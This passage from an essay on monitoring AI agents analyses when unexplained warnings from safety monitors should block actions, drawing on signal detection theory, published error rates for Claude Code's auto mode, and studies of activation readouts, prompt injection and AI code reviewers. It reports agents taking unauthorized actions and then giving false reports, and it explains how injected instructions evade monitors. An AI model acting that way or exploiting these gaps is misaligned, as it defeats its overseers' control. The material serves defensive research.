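Under the veto-only rule, if the shop is wrong about the monitor's hit rate, it loses only the monitor's help. Silence can still be evidence, but the shop's safety doesn't depend on how good that evidence is. Anthropic and OpenAI accept that dependence by using substitute approvers.

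An action can also need someone's approval even when it is unlikely to cause harm. The accountants may be entitled to keep `orders_2019` even if deleting it would probably hurt nobody, so a score of 0.02 is no substitute for their consent.

The absence of a warning can still help the shop's reviewers decide how to spend their time. They could examine flagged deletions first and for longer, as long as somebody still approves the unflagged ones. However, reviewers may come to rely on the absence of a warning.

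### A track record in place of reasons

Neither formula contains a term for the monitor's reasons, which is the core of the argument that a warning needs a track record rather than an explanation. A block is justified when the probability of harm is high enough, given how bad each kind of error would be. That probability depends on *p*, *h* and *f*, which operators can estimate by counting outcomes, without knowing how the monitor reaches its verdicts. So an unexplained warning can justify a block, and it shifts the odds exactly as far as an explained warning from a monitor with the same error rates.

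The argument is sound but incomplete, because a reason can give the developer something to check. If the monitor reported that the accountants query the table every December, the developer could check the query log to find out whether this warning was one of the 80 correct ones or one of the 495 false alarms. Without a reason, all 575 warnings look alike, and each has the same 14 percent chance of being correct.

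A track record also has to be large enough. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many harmless actions are needed to put a limit on the false-alarm rate. Suppose the shop runs the monitor on *m* independent harmless actions and sets the threshold at the highest score among them. The probability that the true false-alarm rate is above a limit α is then at most (1 − α)*ᵐ*. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is no more than 5 percent, the shop needs 0.95*ᵐ* ≤ 0.05, which means at least 59 harmless actions. For a limit of 10 percent, it needs at least 29. One of Gao's four tests, on agents that operate customer-management software through a browser, had only 23 independent harmless cases, so the procedure set no threshold.

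The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task do not count as ten cases. Even 59 harmless actions establish nothing about the hit rate, which is the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags.

### Does the warning concern the action or the situation?

A monitor can have an excellent record and still not help a developer decide whether to allow a particular command. Suppose 575 of the 10,000 proposals are production deletions, 80 of them harmful, and the monitor flags all production deletions and nothing else. Its hit rate is 80 percent and its false-alarm rate is 5 percent, the same as before. A flagged proposal still has a 14 percent chance of being harmful. But the developer already knows that the command is a production deletion, so the warning adds no information. A one-line rule could replace this monitor, because it flags every production deletion, whether harmful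 or harmless.

The fault is easy to miss because harmful actions cluster in certain situations, so a monitor that detects only the situation will score well on any test that mixes situations. To find the fault, testers have to hold the situation fixed and change only whether the action is harmful.

Looking more narrowly at each action doesn't solve the problem either, since the harm may lie in how the action relates to the task. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (He, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested nine measures of single steps on agent runs. Every step used legitimate tools, but some runs had drifted away from what the user asked for. Results are reported as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best combination of measure and model reached 0.73, and one measure stayed close to guessing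 on all three models tested. When a model instead scored whole runs on whether the agent had stayed within its role, its goal and its evidence, AUROC rose above 0.97.

### An experiment with matched tasks

For *The Agent Knew*, Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026) wrote 24 task templates for work such as data exports, access grants and backups. They built each task in two versions that differ in a single fact, which determines whether a critical action is authorized. The task, tools and random seed are the same in both versions, and the tools are mock-ups that touch no real system.

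In one task, the finance department wants the monthly cloud bill under $5,000. The agent finds that stopping one development cluster would be enough. In the unauthorized version, the cluster's record shows that another team has reserved it for a customer demonstration and that nobody may stop it. Agents built on two of the tested models stopped it anyway.

The monitor is a linear readout of the model's internal activations, the long lists of numbers a language model computes as it processes text. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds the results to produce one score. The monitor computes this score after the agent finishes reasoning for a turn and before the agent writes the command. Fayyazi and colleagues fitted the weights by contrasting turns in which agents acted without authorization with two kinds of harmless turn, those with the agent's other actions and those with the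 same critical action when it was authorized. The second contrast pushes the readout to respond to authorization rather than the type of action. They then set the threshold at the score that 10 percent of authorized critical actions exceeded, so 10 percent of such actions should trigger false alarms.

On new scenarios with four openly available models, the readout flagged 84 to 98 percent of violations and 7 to 14 percent of authorized critical actions. A flag therefore multiplied the odds of a violation by at least 6, even between actions that look the same from outside. The readout's AUROC was 0.985 when violations were compared with the agent's other actions and 0.916 when they were compared with authorized versions of the same action. The first comparison is easier because the situation differs too, but 0.916 is still far above chance, so recognising the situation can't explain the result.

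The researchers also tested what happens when software acts on the flags. On the first flag in a task, the system makes the agent rewrite its turn while adding a fixed pattern to its activations that pushes it away from violations, a technique called steering. On every later flag, the system asks an approver about the proposed action before it runs. If the readout raises no flag, the action proceeds as it would have without the readout.

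Each test resumed a task just before the agent had originally taken the critical action and followed it for 12 more turns. The violation rates are therefore much higher than in ordinary runs, where the four agents broke the rules in 2 to 13 percent of cases after reading the decisive fact.

| Model | Violations, without and with the system | Authorized work completed, without and with | Questions to the approver per authorized task |
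|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 70% → 9% | 99.5% → 100% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.8 | 41% → 7% | 95.5% → 95% | 0.045 |
| Muse | 35% → 20% | 100% → 99.5% | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss | 78% → 60% | 93% → 93.5% | 0.015 |

Violations fell in all four, with little harm to authorized work, but the effect was weak on gpt-oss. One likely cause is that the system runs the rewritten action without checking it again, so a rewrite that still breaks the rule goes through.

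Screening every action mattered. When the researchers steered only one turn, many violations returned later in the same task (70 percent of them on Gemma-4). When they steered on every flag without consulting the approver, violations on Gemma-4 fell from 68 to 15 percent, but completed authorized work also fell, from 100 to 94 percent. Adding the approver recovered that work. In Gemma-4's unauthorized tasks, the system referred 51 actions to the approver, which blocked 29 and allowed 22 that were in fact permitted, whereas a plain veto would have stopped all 51.

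This approver was a simulation that knew the correct permission rule for each scenario and applied it, whereas a real developer often won't know the right answer. The researchers also tried a language model as the approver, giving it only the record of the session. When told to deny unclear cases, it blocked authorized work. When it could pass them to a person, the benefits remained, and the person had to answer about a quarter of the questions. That test used logged questions, not live tasks.

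The system itself asks the approver before the action runs, so the approver isn't misled about what has already happened. Agents in the study sometimes broke a rule first and then asked for permission as though the action were still pending. Across 1,081 violations by agents that had read the decisive fact, the final report was false in 70 percent of the cases with such a late request and in 8 percent of the others.

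These results don't show that reading internal activations works better than reading text. At the moment of decision, the readout's AUROC against all types of harmless action was 0.941, compared with 0.934 for a text classifier trained on everything the agent had seen and written, and 0.944 for a language model that read the agent's written reasoning. Against authorized versions of the same action, the two text monitors scored 0.945 and 0.949, and the readout scored 0.916. A gate driven by the reasoning monitor prevented about as many violations as one driven by the readout at the same false-alarm rate. The trained text classifier was also somewhat better than the readout at predicting false reports when nobody had pressed the agent to hide its reasoning.

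The readout did have an advantage just after the agent had read the decisive fact, though its AUROC there was only 0.58. It also predicted false reports better than the reasoning monitor when the researchers told agents to keep permissions out of their reasoning. Its clearest advantage is speed. The whole gate added less than a tenth of a second per action, while a call to the reasoning monitor took 33 seconds. A developer who can accept that delay gives up little accuracy by choosing the reasoning monitor, and may get an explanation as well. But the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that newer models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning, so the reasoning monitor may become a worse choice over time.

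The same study shows how a monitor can give no warning even when an action is unsafe. The readout responds to the agent's own belief that an action is unauthorized. On AgentDojo, a public test of prompt injections, the planted instructions were signed in the user's name, so the agents believed the user had authorized them and the readout gave no warning. The monitor failed because the attack had deceived the agent whose beliefs it was reading, even though nobody had tampered with the monitor itself.

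After Fayyazi and colleagues refitted the readout on 29 AgentDojo tasks, the gate cut successful attacks on other tasks from 11.7 to 5.7 percent for Gemma-4 and from 28.5 to 17.5 percent for gpt-oss, with no loss of ordinary work. The activations carried usable information about the attack, but the original readout had learned to detect something else. They did not test agents trained to hide their intentions from the readout.

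### Error rates that shift

The argument for acting on a track record assumes that past error rates will hold. A good deal of evidence suggests that they often don't, even without an attacker.

Gao tested probes, monitors that read a model's internal activations, on AgentDojo. Thresholds meant to give false alarms in at most 10 percent of cases gave them in 18.7 to 20 percent. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the earlier cases, a false alarm rate of 18.7 percent or more would have had a probability of about 0.2 percent. One probe scored well overall, with an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs, but at the threshold for 5 percent false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

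Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, found a similar shift in detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. They set the detectors' thresholds to flag 5 percent of a tidy collection of harmless instructions, then tested the detectors on harmless prompts from real users. One detector flagged 12 to 27 percent of those prompts, depending on the model it was attached to.

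If 1 percent of actions are harmful and a monitor flags 80 percent of those, the chance that a flagged action is harmful depends heavily on the false alarm rate. When the monitor flags 5 percent of harmless actions, that chance is 14 percent. When it flags 20 percent of them, the chance falls to about 4 percent. The monitor still ranks actions as before, but its flags are much weaker evidence of harm.

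Often the remedy is to keep the monitor and reset its threshold. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a detector for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Its normal scores were high on structured tasks, and lower and more varied on open-ended summaries. Clean and triggered inputs could still be told apart on average in all four domains, but a threshold chosen in one domain could be badly wrong in another. *SpecGuard* recommends setting the threshold on traffic that resembles the real deployment. For the shop, that means measuring the monitor's scores on its own agent's database work, and again when the agent or the work changes.

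A monitor's false-alarm rate is easier to re-measure than its hit rate. Developers notice within days if false alarms double, because their work keeps stopping. But if the hit rate halves, the monitor gives fewer warnings, and nobody notices until a harmful action gets through.

Error rates also depend on whether the operator counts actions or tasks. If a monitor flags 5 percent of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will give at least one false alarm in about 40 percent of harmless ten-action tasks (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Gao gives this figure and 64 percent for twenty actions. If one of the ten actions is harmful and the monitor's hit rate is 80 percent, it will flag at least one action in 87 percent of such tasks. Learning that it flagged something during a ten-action task therefore multiplies the odds of harm by only about 2.2, compared with 16 for a flag on a particular action,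 so a developer learns very little from an end-of-day report that the monitor objected a few times.

### Warnings that nobody can contest

When the monitor blocks a developer's command and gives only a score, the developer has no reasoning to dispute, even if the error rates hold. A good average doesn't show whether that particular block was correct.

He and colleagues built a monitor that avoids much of this. A language model fills in a fixed form for each step, with entries such as whether the action fits the agent's role and what evidence supports it. The monitor then computes its decision from the entries using fixed weights, so anyone can replay the decision and see which entry caused it. With the two larger models filling in the forms, it detected runs that drifted from their task with an F1 score above 93 percent, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms. A developer could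 dispute a single entry. How the language model reads each step is still opaque, but people can compare each entry with what the agent did.

Opaque monitors are also harder to correct because blocking an action prevents the evidence that would show whether the block was right. If a monitor blocks the deletion of `orders_2019`, the table stays, and nobody finds out whether the accountants would have needed it. False alarms and correct ones look the same in the log, so an operator who counts every block as a success will see a perfect record, however bad the monitor is.

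The shop can deal with this by having the monitor warn without blocking for the first few months, or by having someone investigate a random sample of blocked actions afterwards. Both take time, and the first lets some harmful actions through. Without either, the monitor's track record stops growing once it starts blocking actions, and the argument based on that record gets weaker each month.

The objection limits what unexplained warnings justify, but it doesn't defeat the case for acting on them. A monitor's good record can justify stopping an action while someone looks into it. It can't show that this particular action was wrong, so the developer should have some way to get that question decided on the facts about the table.

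### Socrates' divine sign

The best-known unexplained warnings in philosophy are those Socrates described at his trial in Athens in 399 BC. In Plato's *Apology* (31c–d), he says that a kind of divine voice has come to him since childhood. It always turns him away from something he is about to do and never urges him to do anything. A review of essays on the sign in NDPR, an online journal of philosophy reviews, describes it the same way.

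Socrates' sign gave no reasons. When it opposed his entering politics, he supplied his own explanation, that a man who fought for justice in public life would have died long ago without doing the city or himself any good.

After the jury condemned him to death, Socrates took comfort from the sign's silence (40a–c). It had often opposed him before, even over small matters, and had sometimes stopped him mid-speech. That day it had not opposed him when he left home, when he came to the court or at any point while he spoke. He called this strong evidence that what had happened to him was good, and that people who think death is an evil are mistaken.

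Bayes' rule supports part of Socrates' argument. A sign that warns him even about trivial mistakes catches a high proportion of them, so its silence on a grave matter should considerably lower the probability that he is making one. But the sign had always concerned what Socrates himself was about to do, so its silence is evidence that he was right to come to court and to speak as he did. His conclusion that death is no evil goes well beyond that evidence.

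Socrates also didn't treat the sign's silence as permission. He had his own reasons for appearing in court and refusing to beg for his life, and he drew his conclusion from the silence only after the verdict. He acted on his own judgement, stopped when the sign opposed him, and took its silence as reassurance, as he would under a veto-only rule.

Socrates's evidence for the sign's reliability has the same gap as the shop's log. Because he obeyed the warnings, he rarely saw what would have happened if he hadn't. Xenophon, another of his followers, claims in the *Memorabilia* that friends who ignored advice based on the sign came to regret it. Those cases would help fill the gap, but Xenophon was writing to defend Socrates, and in his version the sign also recommends actions.

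Scholars disagree about whether the sign could override a judgement Socrates had reached by reasoning. In Plato's *Crito* (46b), Socrates says he follows only the argument that seems best to him on reflection. Hauptli's *Socrates* (2023) describes the resulting tension between Socrates' commitments to philosophy and to religion.

Gregory Vlastos, a leading twentieth-century Socrates scholar, argued that the sign could not really conflict with Socrates' reasoning. In his view, the god causes Socrates to hear the voice, but no passage in Plato suggests that the god also gives him the correct interpretation. Socrates has to work out the meaning himself, so his reasoning has final authority. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith reply that the sign can overrule a decision he has already reached by reasoning, and that he is rational to obey it. BMCR (2006), a review in a classics journal, credits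 them with a thorough criticism of Vlastos's "reductionism". Mark McPherran also disagreed with Vlastos on a related point. According to BMCR (1997), McPherran held that such signs add significantly to what Socrates knows and believes, and the reviewer agreed.

Brickhouse and Smith seem to be right about stopping. To stop, Socrates only has to recognise that the voice opposes what he is doing. Vlastos is right, though, that he needs an interpretation to find out what is wrong with the action or what to do instead. Even what to stop can be unclear, since a man interrupted mid-speech may wonder whether the voice opposes his last sentence or the whole speech.

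Plato's examples don't settle how far the override goes. In the *Euthydemus* (272e), the sign comes as Socrates is about to get up and leave a changing room, and he sits down again, giving up very little by obeying. Politics mattered more, but there he found his own reasons to agree with the sign.

Socrates also had a reason to trust his sign, even though it gave no explanations. He believed that it came from a god and that a god would not lie to him. Someone who believes that can reasonably be reassured by the sign's silence. The shop's developer has only the monitor's past results, which a hostile monitor could have produced on purpose.

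## How cautious the threshold should be

A monitor with a good record still needs a threshold. Suppose the shop's monitor scores each proposed deletion, and the developer has to choose the score at which it starts blocking them. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical treatment of decisions from noisy evidence, gives a formula for that score.

### The threshold formula

Let *H* now stand for the net loss that the shop avoids by blocking a harmful action, and *C* for the cost of blocking a harmless one. *H* is a net figure because even a correct block takes up somebody's time. If an action with a certain score has probability *q* of being harmful, blocking it saves *qH* on average and wastes (1 − *q*)*C*. Blocking is worthwhile when

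*qH* > (1 − *q*)*C*, which is the same as *q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

By Bayes' rule, the odds of harm given the score, *q*/(1 − *q*), equal the original odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplied by the likelihood ratio *L*. This ratio is how many times more often harmful actions get that score than harmless ones do. Substituting it gives the rule:

block when *L* > (1 − *p*)*C* / (*pH*).

Suppose 1 percent of the agent's deletions are harmful, and a mistaken block costs $20 of the developer's time. If the agent tries to delete an old server log, and losing a log that somebody needed would cost a net $500, the right-hand side is (0.99 × 20)/(0.01 × 500), or about 4. The monitor should block the deletion only if its score is at least four times as common among harmful deletions as among harmless ones. At that threshold, the deletion has a 3.8 percent chance of being harmful.

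If losing `orders_2019` would cost $5,000, the required ratio falls to about 0.4 and the required chance of harm to 0.4 percent. An average deletion has a 1 percent chance of harm, so the shop should block it unless the monitor's score brings that chance below 0.4 percent. But the shop would then be relying on the monitor to approve deletions, which the veto-only rule was meant to prevent. A required ratio below 1 is therefore a sign that the base permission is too broad, and the shop should have a person approve such deletions. If that person catches nine in ten of the harmful ones, *p* falls to about 0.1 percent among the deletions they approve, and the required ratio rises to about 4.

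### The ROC curve and a fixed false-alarm rate

Each threshold gives the monitor a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every threshold. It runs from the corner where the monitor flags nothing to the corner where it flags everything. A useless monitor's curve is the diagonal between them, and a better monitor's curve bows further above it.

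The average net benefit of a monitor per action is *pHh* − (1 − *p*)*Cf*. Lowering the threshold a little is worthwhile as long as the slope of the ROC curve, which is the gain in *h* divided by the rise in *f*, exceeds (1 − *p*)*C*/(*pH*). The slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the score there, so this is the same rule as before. The AUROC figures in the last section measure the area under the whole curve, so an operator cannot use them to choose a point on it.

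In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved a version of the problem that needs neither costs nor a base rate. The operator fixes the highest acceptable false-alarm rate and looks for the rule that gives the most hits within that limit. They proved that the best rule again flags every case whose likelihood ratio exceeds some cut-off, but here the false-alarm limit determines the cut-off.

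A limit on false alarms suits a team with a fixed amount of time. If the shop's developer can investigate 40 mistaken blocks in every 10,000 harmless actions, the monitor's false-alarm rate can be at most 0.4 percent. The developer can measure that rate on harmless work alone, as Gao and Fayyazi and colleagues did when they set their thresholds. The drawback is that setting the limit still implicitly weighs missed harm against mistaken blocks, and the operator may never find out how much weight missed harm was given.

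### Auto mode's published rates

Anthropic has published error rates for both stages of auto mode's classifier, the fast filter and the slower review of whatever the filter flags. On real work, the filter alone flags 8.5 percent of harmless actions, and the full pipeline blocks 0.4 percent. On real cases of agents overstepping, the filter misses 6.6 percent and the full pipeline misses 17 percent. Anthropic gives no base rate. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a million actions turn out on average like this:

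| | Harmful actions stopped | Harmless actions stopped | False alarms per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 934 | 84,915 | 91 |
| Full pipeline | 830 | 3,996 | 4.8 |

About one in six of the full pipeline's blocks is correct, compared with about one in 92 for the filter alone. Dropping the second stage would stop 104 more harmful actions and 80,919 more harmless ones, or about 778 harmless actions for each harmful one. The filter alone is therefore better only if *H*/*C* exceeds about 778. If a mistaken block causes a dollar's worth of delay, a missed harmful action would have to do more than $778 of damage on average.

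An operator could also use no classifier, or block everything that the classifier would have judged. Each option is best over a certain range of *H*/*C*, and those ranges move with the base rate:

| Base rate | Full pipeline beats no classifier above | Filter alone beats full pipeline above | Blocking everything beats filter alone above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5 | 77 | 1,370 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.8 | 778 | 13,850 |
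| 1 in 10,000 | 48 | 7,788 | 138,600 |

When one action in 1,000 is harmful, the full pipeline is the best of the four if missing a harmful action is between about 5 and 778 times as bad as mistakenly blocking a harmless one. An operator who chooses it is acting as though the ratio falls in that range.

The harm from a mistaken block depends on what happens next. In auto mode it is usually a single retry, which makes *C* small and favours a cautious threshold. But *C* stays small only while most retries succeed, and none would if the classifier blocked everything. When Claude Code runs without a user to consult, it ends the process once it reaches the limit on blocks, so a mistaken block at that point loses the whole run.

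The figure of 778 is also much less precise than it looks. The false-alarm rates come from 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic's employees, but the miss rates come from only 52 actions. Anthropic collected those from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. The 17 percent rate is nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. The filter's 6.6 percent does not correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so it may be an average over repeated runs.

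The two stages differ by about five actions. If the true difference were two, using the filter alone would be better only above a ratio of about 2,100, and if it were ten, above about 420. This cutoff also depends on the kind of harm. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out of the company, the filter missed 1.8 percent and the full pipeline missed 5.7 percent, so the filter alone would be better above a ratio of about 2,075.

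The harmful and harmless actions came from different sets, so the rates also don't measure how well the classifier separates the two within a single kind of task. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (2026), an independent test of auto mode, used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was deliberately ambiguous. Its 128 scenarios covered branch clean-up, job cancellation, service restarts and the removal of build files, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Of 253 actions, 142 went beyond what the user had authorized. Auto mode let 115 of those run (81 percent) and blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions (19.8 percent).

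In that test, auto mode stopped 19 percent of the unauthorized actions and almost 20 percent of the acceptable ones, so a block was no evidence of harm. No threshold formula can make a monitor useful when it performs this way. The result does not describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose hard cases and more than half of the actions were unauthorized. Some of the misses were also file edits that auto mode never sends to the classifier. But an agent asked to clean up a database faces the same kind of ambiguity, so the shop would be unwise to rely on the published 17 percent for that work.

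### Smoke detectors and snakes

If one in 1,000 actions is harmful, switching off auto mode's classifier would reduce the total number of mistakes. Without it, 1,000 harmful actions in a million get through. The full pipeline makes about 4,170 mistakes, nearly all of which are blocks on harmless actions. The classifier is still worth using if missing a harmful action does more than about five times as much harm as blocking a harmless one.

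Psychologists have used the same reasoning to explain why people misjudge things in predictable directions. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, started with fire alarms, which engineers bias towards false alarms because missing a fire is much worse. Such a bias may increase the number of errors but reduce the total harm they do. They argued that natural selection would have favoured similar biases in people wherever one kind of error regularly had worse consequences than the other.

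Their examples came from courtship. They predicted that women would underestimate men's willingness to commit, because trusting a man who then left had been the more harmful mistake for women in the past. In a survey of 217 students, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, and men rated it at 3.96. This fits the prediction but doesn't show which group was closer to the truth.

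In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) express the theory using signal detection mathematics. In one example, an animal sees something that may be a snake or a stick, and sticks are nine times as common. If failing to notice a snake is fifty times as harmful as a needless retreat, the animal should retreat even when a stick would be five times as likely as a snake to look that way. The chance that it is facing a snake is then about 2 percent.

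The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle and applies it to the body's defences, such as pain, cough and panic. In *The smoke detector principle* (2018), Nesse imagines an animal that hears a noise that may come from a lion. The animal would use 100 calories running away and lose 10,000 in an attack, so it should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 percent. He concludes that 99 percent of such flights will be false alarms, even though the system is working normally.

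The 99 percent applies only to noises that just reach the threshold. Louder noises are more likely to come from lions, so the share of false alarms among all flights is lower. The size of the difference depends on how well the evidence separates lions from other animals. Nesse's earlier *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005) works through a case in which a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a needless response and one cue in ten comes from a real danger. When the average dangerous cue is two standard deviations above the average harmless one, 89 percent of all responses are false alarms. When the gap is four standard deviations, the share falls to 65 percent, and the animal still misses fewer than one danger in 1,000.

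So a high rate of false alarms can be justified when a monitor must catch rare and very harmful actions, but it can also result from a poor monitor. Better evidence reduces false alarms with little loss of safety. An operator who defends every mistaken block by comparing the monitor to a smoke detector should be able to say what *H*, *C* and *p* are. Nesse admits to finding no measurements of how much real danger cues overlap with harmless ones.

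### Caution belongs in the decision

McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, object that error management theory can confuse biased behaviour with biased belief, a distinction that matters for the design of monitors. An animal that runs from a stick need not believe that the stick is a snake. It may correctly estimate the chance of a snake at 2 percent and run because 2 percent is enough, in which case its behaviour is biased but its belief is accurate. McKay and Efferson argue that Haselton and Nettle blur this distinction by defining a belief as behaving or reasoning as if something were true.

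In their model, someone who always takes the better option acts once their belief reaches 1/(1 + *z*), where *z* is the cost of the worse error divided by the cost of the other. This is the earlier formula *C*/(*C* + *H*) in different notation. The threshold is 50 percent when the costs are equal, 9 percent when *z* is 10, and 1 percent when *z* is 100. Most of the drop happens by *z* = 10, so even a modest difference in costs can make accurate people behave very cautiously.

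McKay and Efferson argue that a distorted belief helps only if something prevents an accurate one, for example if computing it would take the brain too much energy. A person who knew exactly when an approaching object would arrive would do best to keep that estimate and get ready early. Later writers have made this condition part of the theory. Johnson and colleagues (2013) treat a bias as the best available solution only within the limits that the mind and its evolutionary history impose.

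The estimate of risk should be separate from the decision to block. The monitor should report a calibrated score, meaning that of all the actions it scores at 2 percent, about 2 percent turn out to be harmful. Because the score describes only the risk, the operator can use it with different thresholds, each set according to the costs. With the shop's figures, a deletion scored at 2 percent should run if it concerns the server log, where the threshold is 3.8 percent, but not if it concerns `orders_2019`, where the threshold is 0.4 percent.

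If a monitor's designers build caution into its score, the operator may count the harm of a miss twice. Suppose the monitor gives a score of 20 percent to an action whose real risk is 2 percent. An operator who considers a miss ten times as bad as a mistaken block will set the threshold at 9 percent, and the monitor will block the action even though its real risk is below that threshold.

### An experiment with AI code reviewers

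When a language model does the reviewing, its score can change simply because the prompt mentions the consequences of a mistake. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, tested this on 720 patches, or proposed code changes. The patches came in pairs that addressed the same reported problem, one of which had passed an automated test while the other had failed. Four AI reviewers estimated the probability that each patch would fail and then accepted or rejected it.

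In the main comparison, each reviewer read the same patch and evidence twice. One prompt treated both errors as equally bad. The other treated accepting a bad patch as ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, and told the reviewer to reject at a failure probability of 9.1 percent or more. Only the decision should have changed, because how bad each error is has no bearing on whether the code works. Yet the reported probabilities moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. For three of the four reviewers, this was clearly more than the difference between two runs of an identical prompt.

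Three of the reviewers gave lower failure probabilities on average when the prompt set a higher penalty for bad patches, so the higher penalty did not simply make the reviewers more cautious. One reviewer, Mistral, often repeated the threshold printed in the prompt as its own estimate.

Kudum and colleagues then separated the two steps. They took the probabilities the reviewers had given under equal costs and applied the 10-to-1 rule to them with ordinary code. The table gives the average loss per pair of patches, counting 10 for accepting the bad patch and 1 for rejecting the good one, so rejecting everything gives a loss of 1.

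| Reviewer | Reviewer decides, with the 10-to-1 costs in its prompt | Code applies the 10-to-1 rule to the equal-cost probability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 2.55 | 1.13 |
| Grok | 1.37 | 1.00 |
| Mistral | 2.48 | 1.01 |
| GPT/Codex | 3.74 | 1.08 |

When their prompts included the costs, all four reviewers did worse than rejecting every patch would have. Moving the decision rule into code removed most of the excess loss. GPT/Codex had the most accurate probabilities of the four when its prompt left out the costs, but made the worst decisions when the prompt included them. So even a reviewer that estimates probabilities well can need the decision rule kept in code.

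The researchers also built a pipeline in which a reviewer estimated the risk without being told how the two kinds of error were weighted, a second model gave its own score, and code combined the two scores and applied the threshold. When the errors were weighted equally, the pipeline accepted 58 to 68 percent of the patches and did better than the reviewer's score alone. With the 10-to-1 weighting, it rejected every patch.

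That last result depends heavily on the test set, in which half of the patches failed by design. A score could bring the risk from 50 percent to below 9.1 percent only if it was more than ten times as likely for a good patch as for a bad one, and no score was that informative. If only 1 percent of patches failed, an average patch would already be well below the threshold. Scoring patches without considering how bad each kind of mistake would be keeps that judgment from distorting the risk estimate, but it doesn't make the scores more informative.

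Auto mode's fast filter combines the two steps, since its prompt already sets the level of caution and it answers only yes or no. The shop gets no probability to compare with its own costs. It can edit the written rules to protect the production database, but it cannot apply a different threshold to the same judgement.

### How false alarms add up

If auto mode's errors are independent, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent gives a session of 200 harmless actions about a 55 percent chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of at least one mistaken block. The fast filter alone would block about 17 of the 200. A session would reach auto mode's limit of twenty blocks after about 235 harmless actions with the fast filter alone, compared with about 5,000 with the full pipeline.

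In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because the actions in one task resemble each other. Clustering means that fewer sessions have a mistaken block, but the affected sessions have several. The shop's developer might see many mistaken blocks during a week of database clean-up, even if the average rate across all work stays at 0.4 percent.

Nesse uses parking to show how small losses add up. Many towns ban parking beside fire hydrants, although a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on fewer than one day in 100,000. Losing the space for a day matters little, but Nesse suggests that over decades the total loss may exceed the benefit, and that a town might be safer if it put parking meters there and gave the money to the fire department.

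The threshold formula allows for this as long as each block does the same amount of harm, but it fails when blocks use up something limited. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, a study of animals that listen to other species' warnings, cites models in which every flight drains an animal's energy reserves, so the tenth flight of the day may do far more harm than the first. A developer with an hour to investigate blocks is in a similar position. If people start to ignore the warnings, the hit rate of the whole system also falls.

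False alarms also accumulate across monitors. Suppose the shop installs ten independent monitors, each with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, and any one of them can block an action. A harmless action gets past all ten with probability 0.99¹⁰, so together they block 9.6 percent of harmless actions.

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied organisations with this structure in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They asked how an organisation's design affects its mistakes when its members sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. In a hierarchy, every level must approve a project, so each level has a veto. In a polyarchy, one approval from anybody is enough. Compared with a single reviewer, a hierarchy accepts fewer projects, both good and bad, and a polyarchy accepts more of both.

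The veto-only rule creates a hierarchy, and each added monitor is one more level. The benefit of another level shrinks quickly. Suppose each monitor has a hit rate of 80 percent, all their errors are independent, and one action in 1,000 is harmful:

| Monitors with a veto | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | *H*/*C* needed to justify the last monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.0% | 12 |
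| 2 | 4% | 2.0% | 62 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 306 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 3.9% | 1,515 |

Each new monitor adds almost as many false alarms as the one before, but only a fifth as many hits. In practice, monitors that rely on similar models will often miss the same actions, so a new one may add even fewer hits. Their false alarms will also overlap, so it will add fewer of those too.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, found that a hierarchy should have fewer levels when the mix of projects is better. Their measure of the mix's quality, in the notation used here, is *pH*/[(1 − *p*)*C*], the reciprocal of the threshold formula. When nearly all of an agent's proposals are harmless, the mix is very good, so a long chain of vetoes makes sense only if the rare harmful action would do extreme damage.

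They also found that when a committee grows, the number of approvals it requires should grow by less than the number of new members. A committee that still requires unanimity as it grows will usually become too strict. For the shop's ten monitors, this suggests blocking an action only when at least two object. Under the same assumptions, the share of harmless actions blocked drops from 9.6 percent to about 0.4 percent, and hardly any harmful actions get through. The guarantee behind the veto-only rule still holds.

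That calculation assumes that all ten monitors look for the same thing. If only one can recognise a deletion that breaks the accountants' rules, requiring a second objection would prevent it from blocking that deletion by itself. The shop could let a specialised monitor keep its own veto and require agreement only among the general ones.

In these terms, the two stages of auto mode's classifier form a polyarchy, because an action runs as soon as either stage allows it. As expected, the published figures show that the second stage clears about 95 percent of the first-stage filter's false alarms but also mistakenly clears about 11 percent of the actions the filter correctly flagged.

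### Unknown risks, unlimited losses and adversaries

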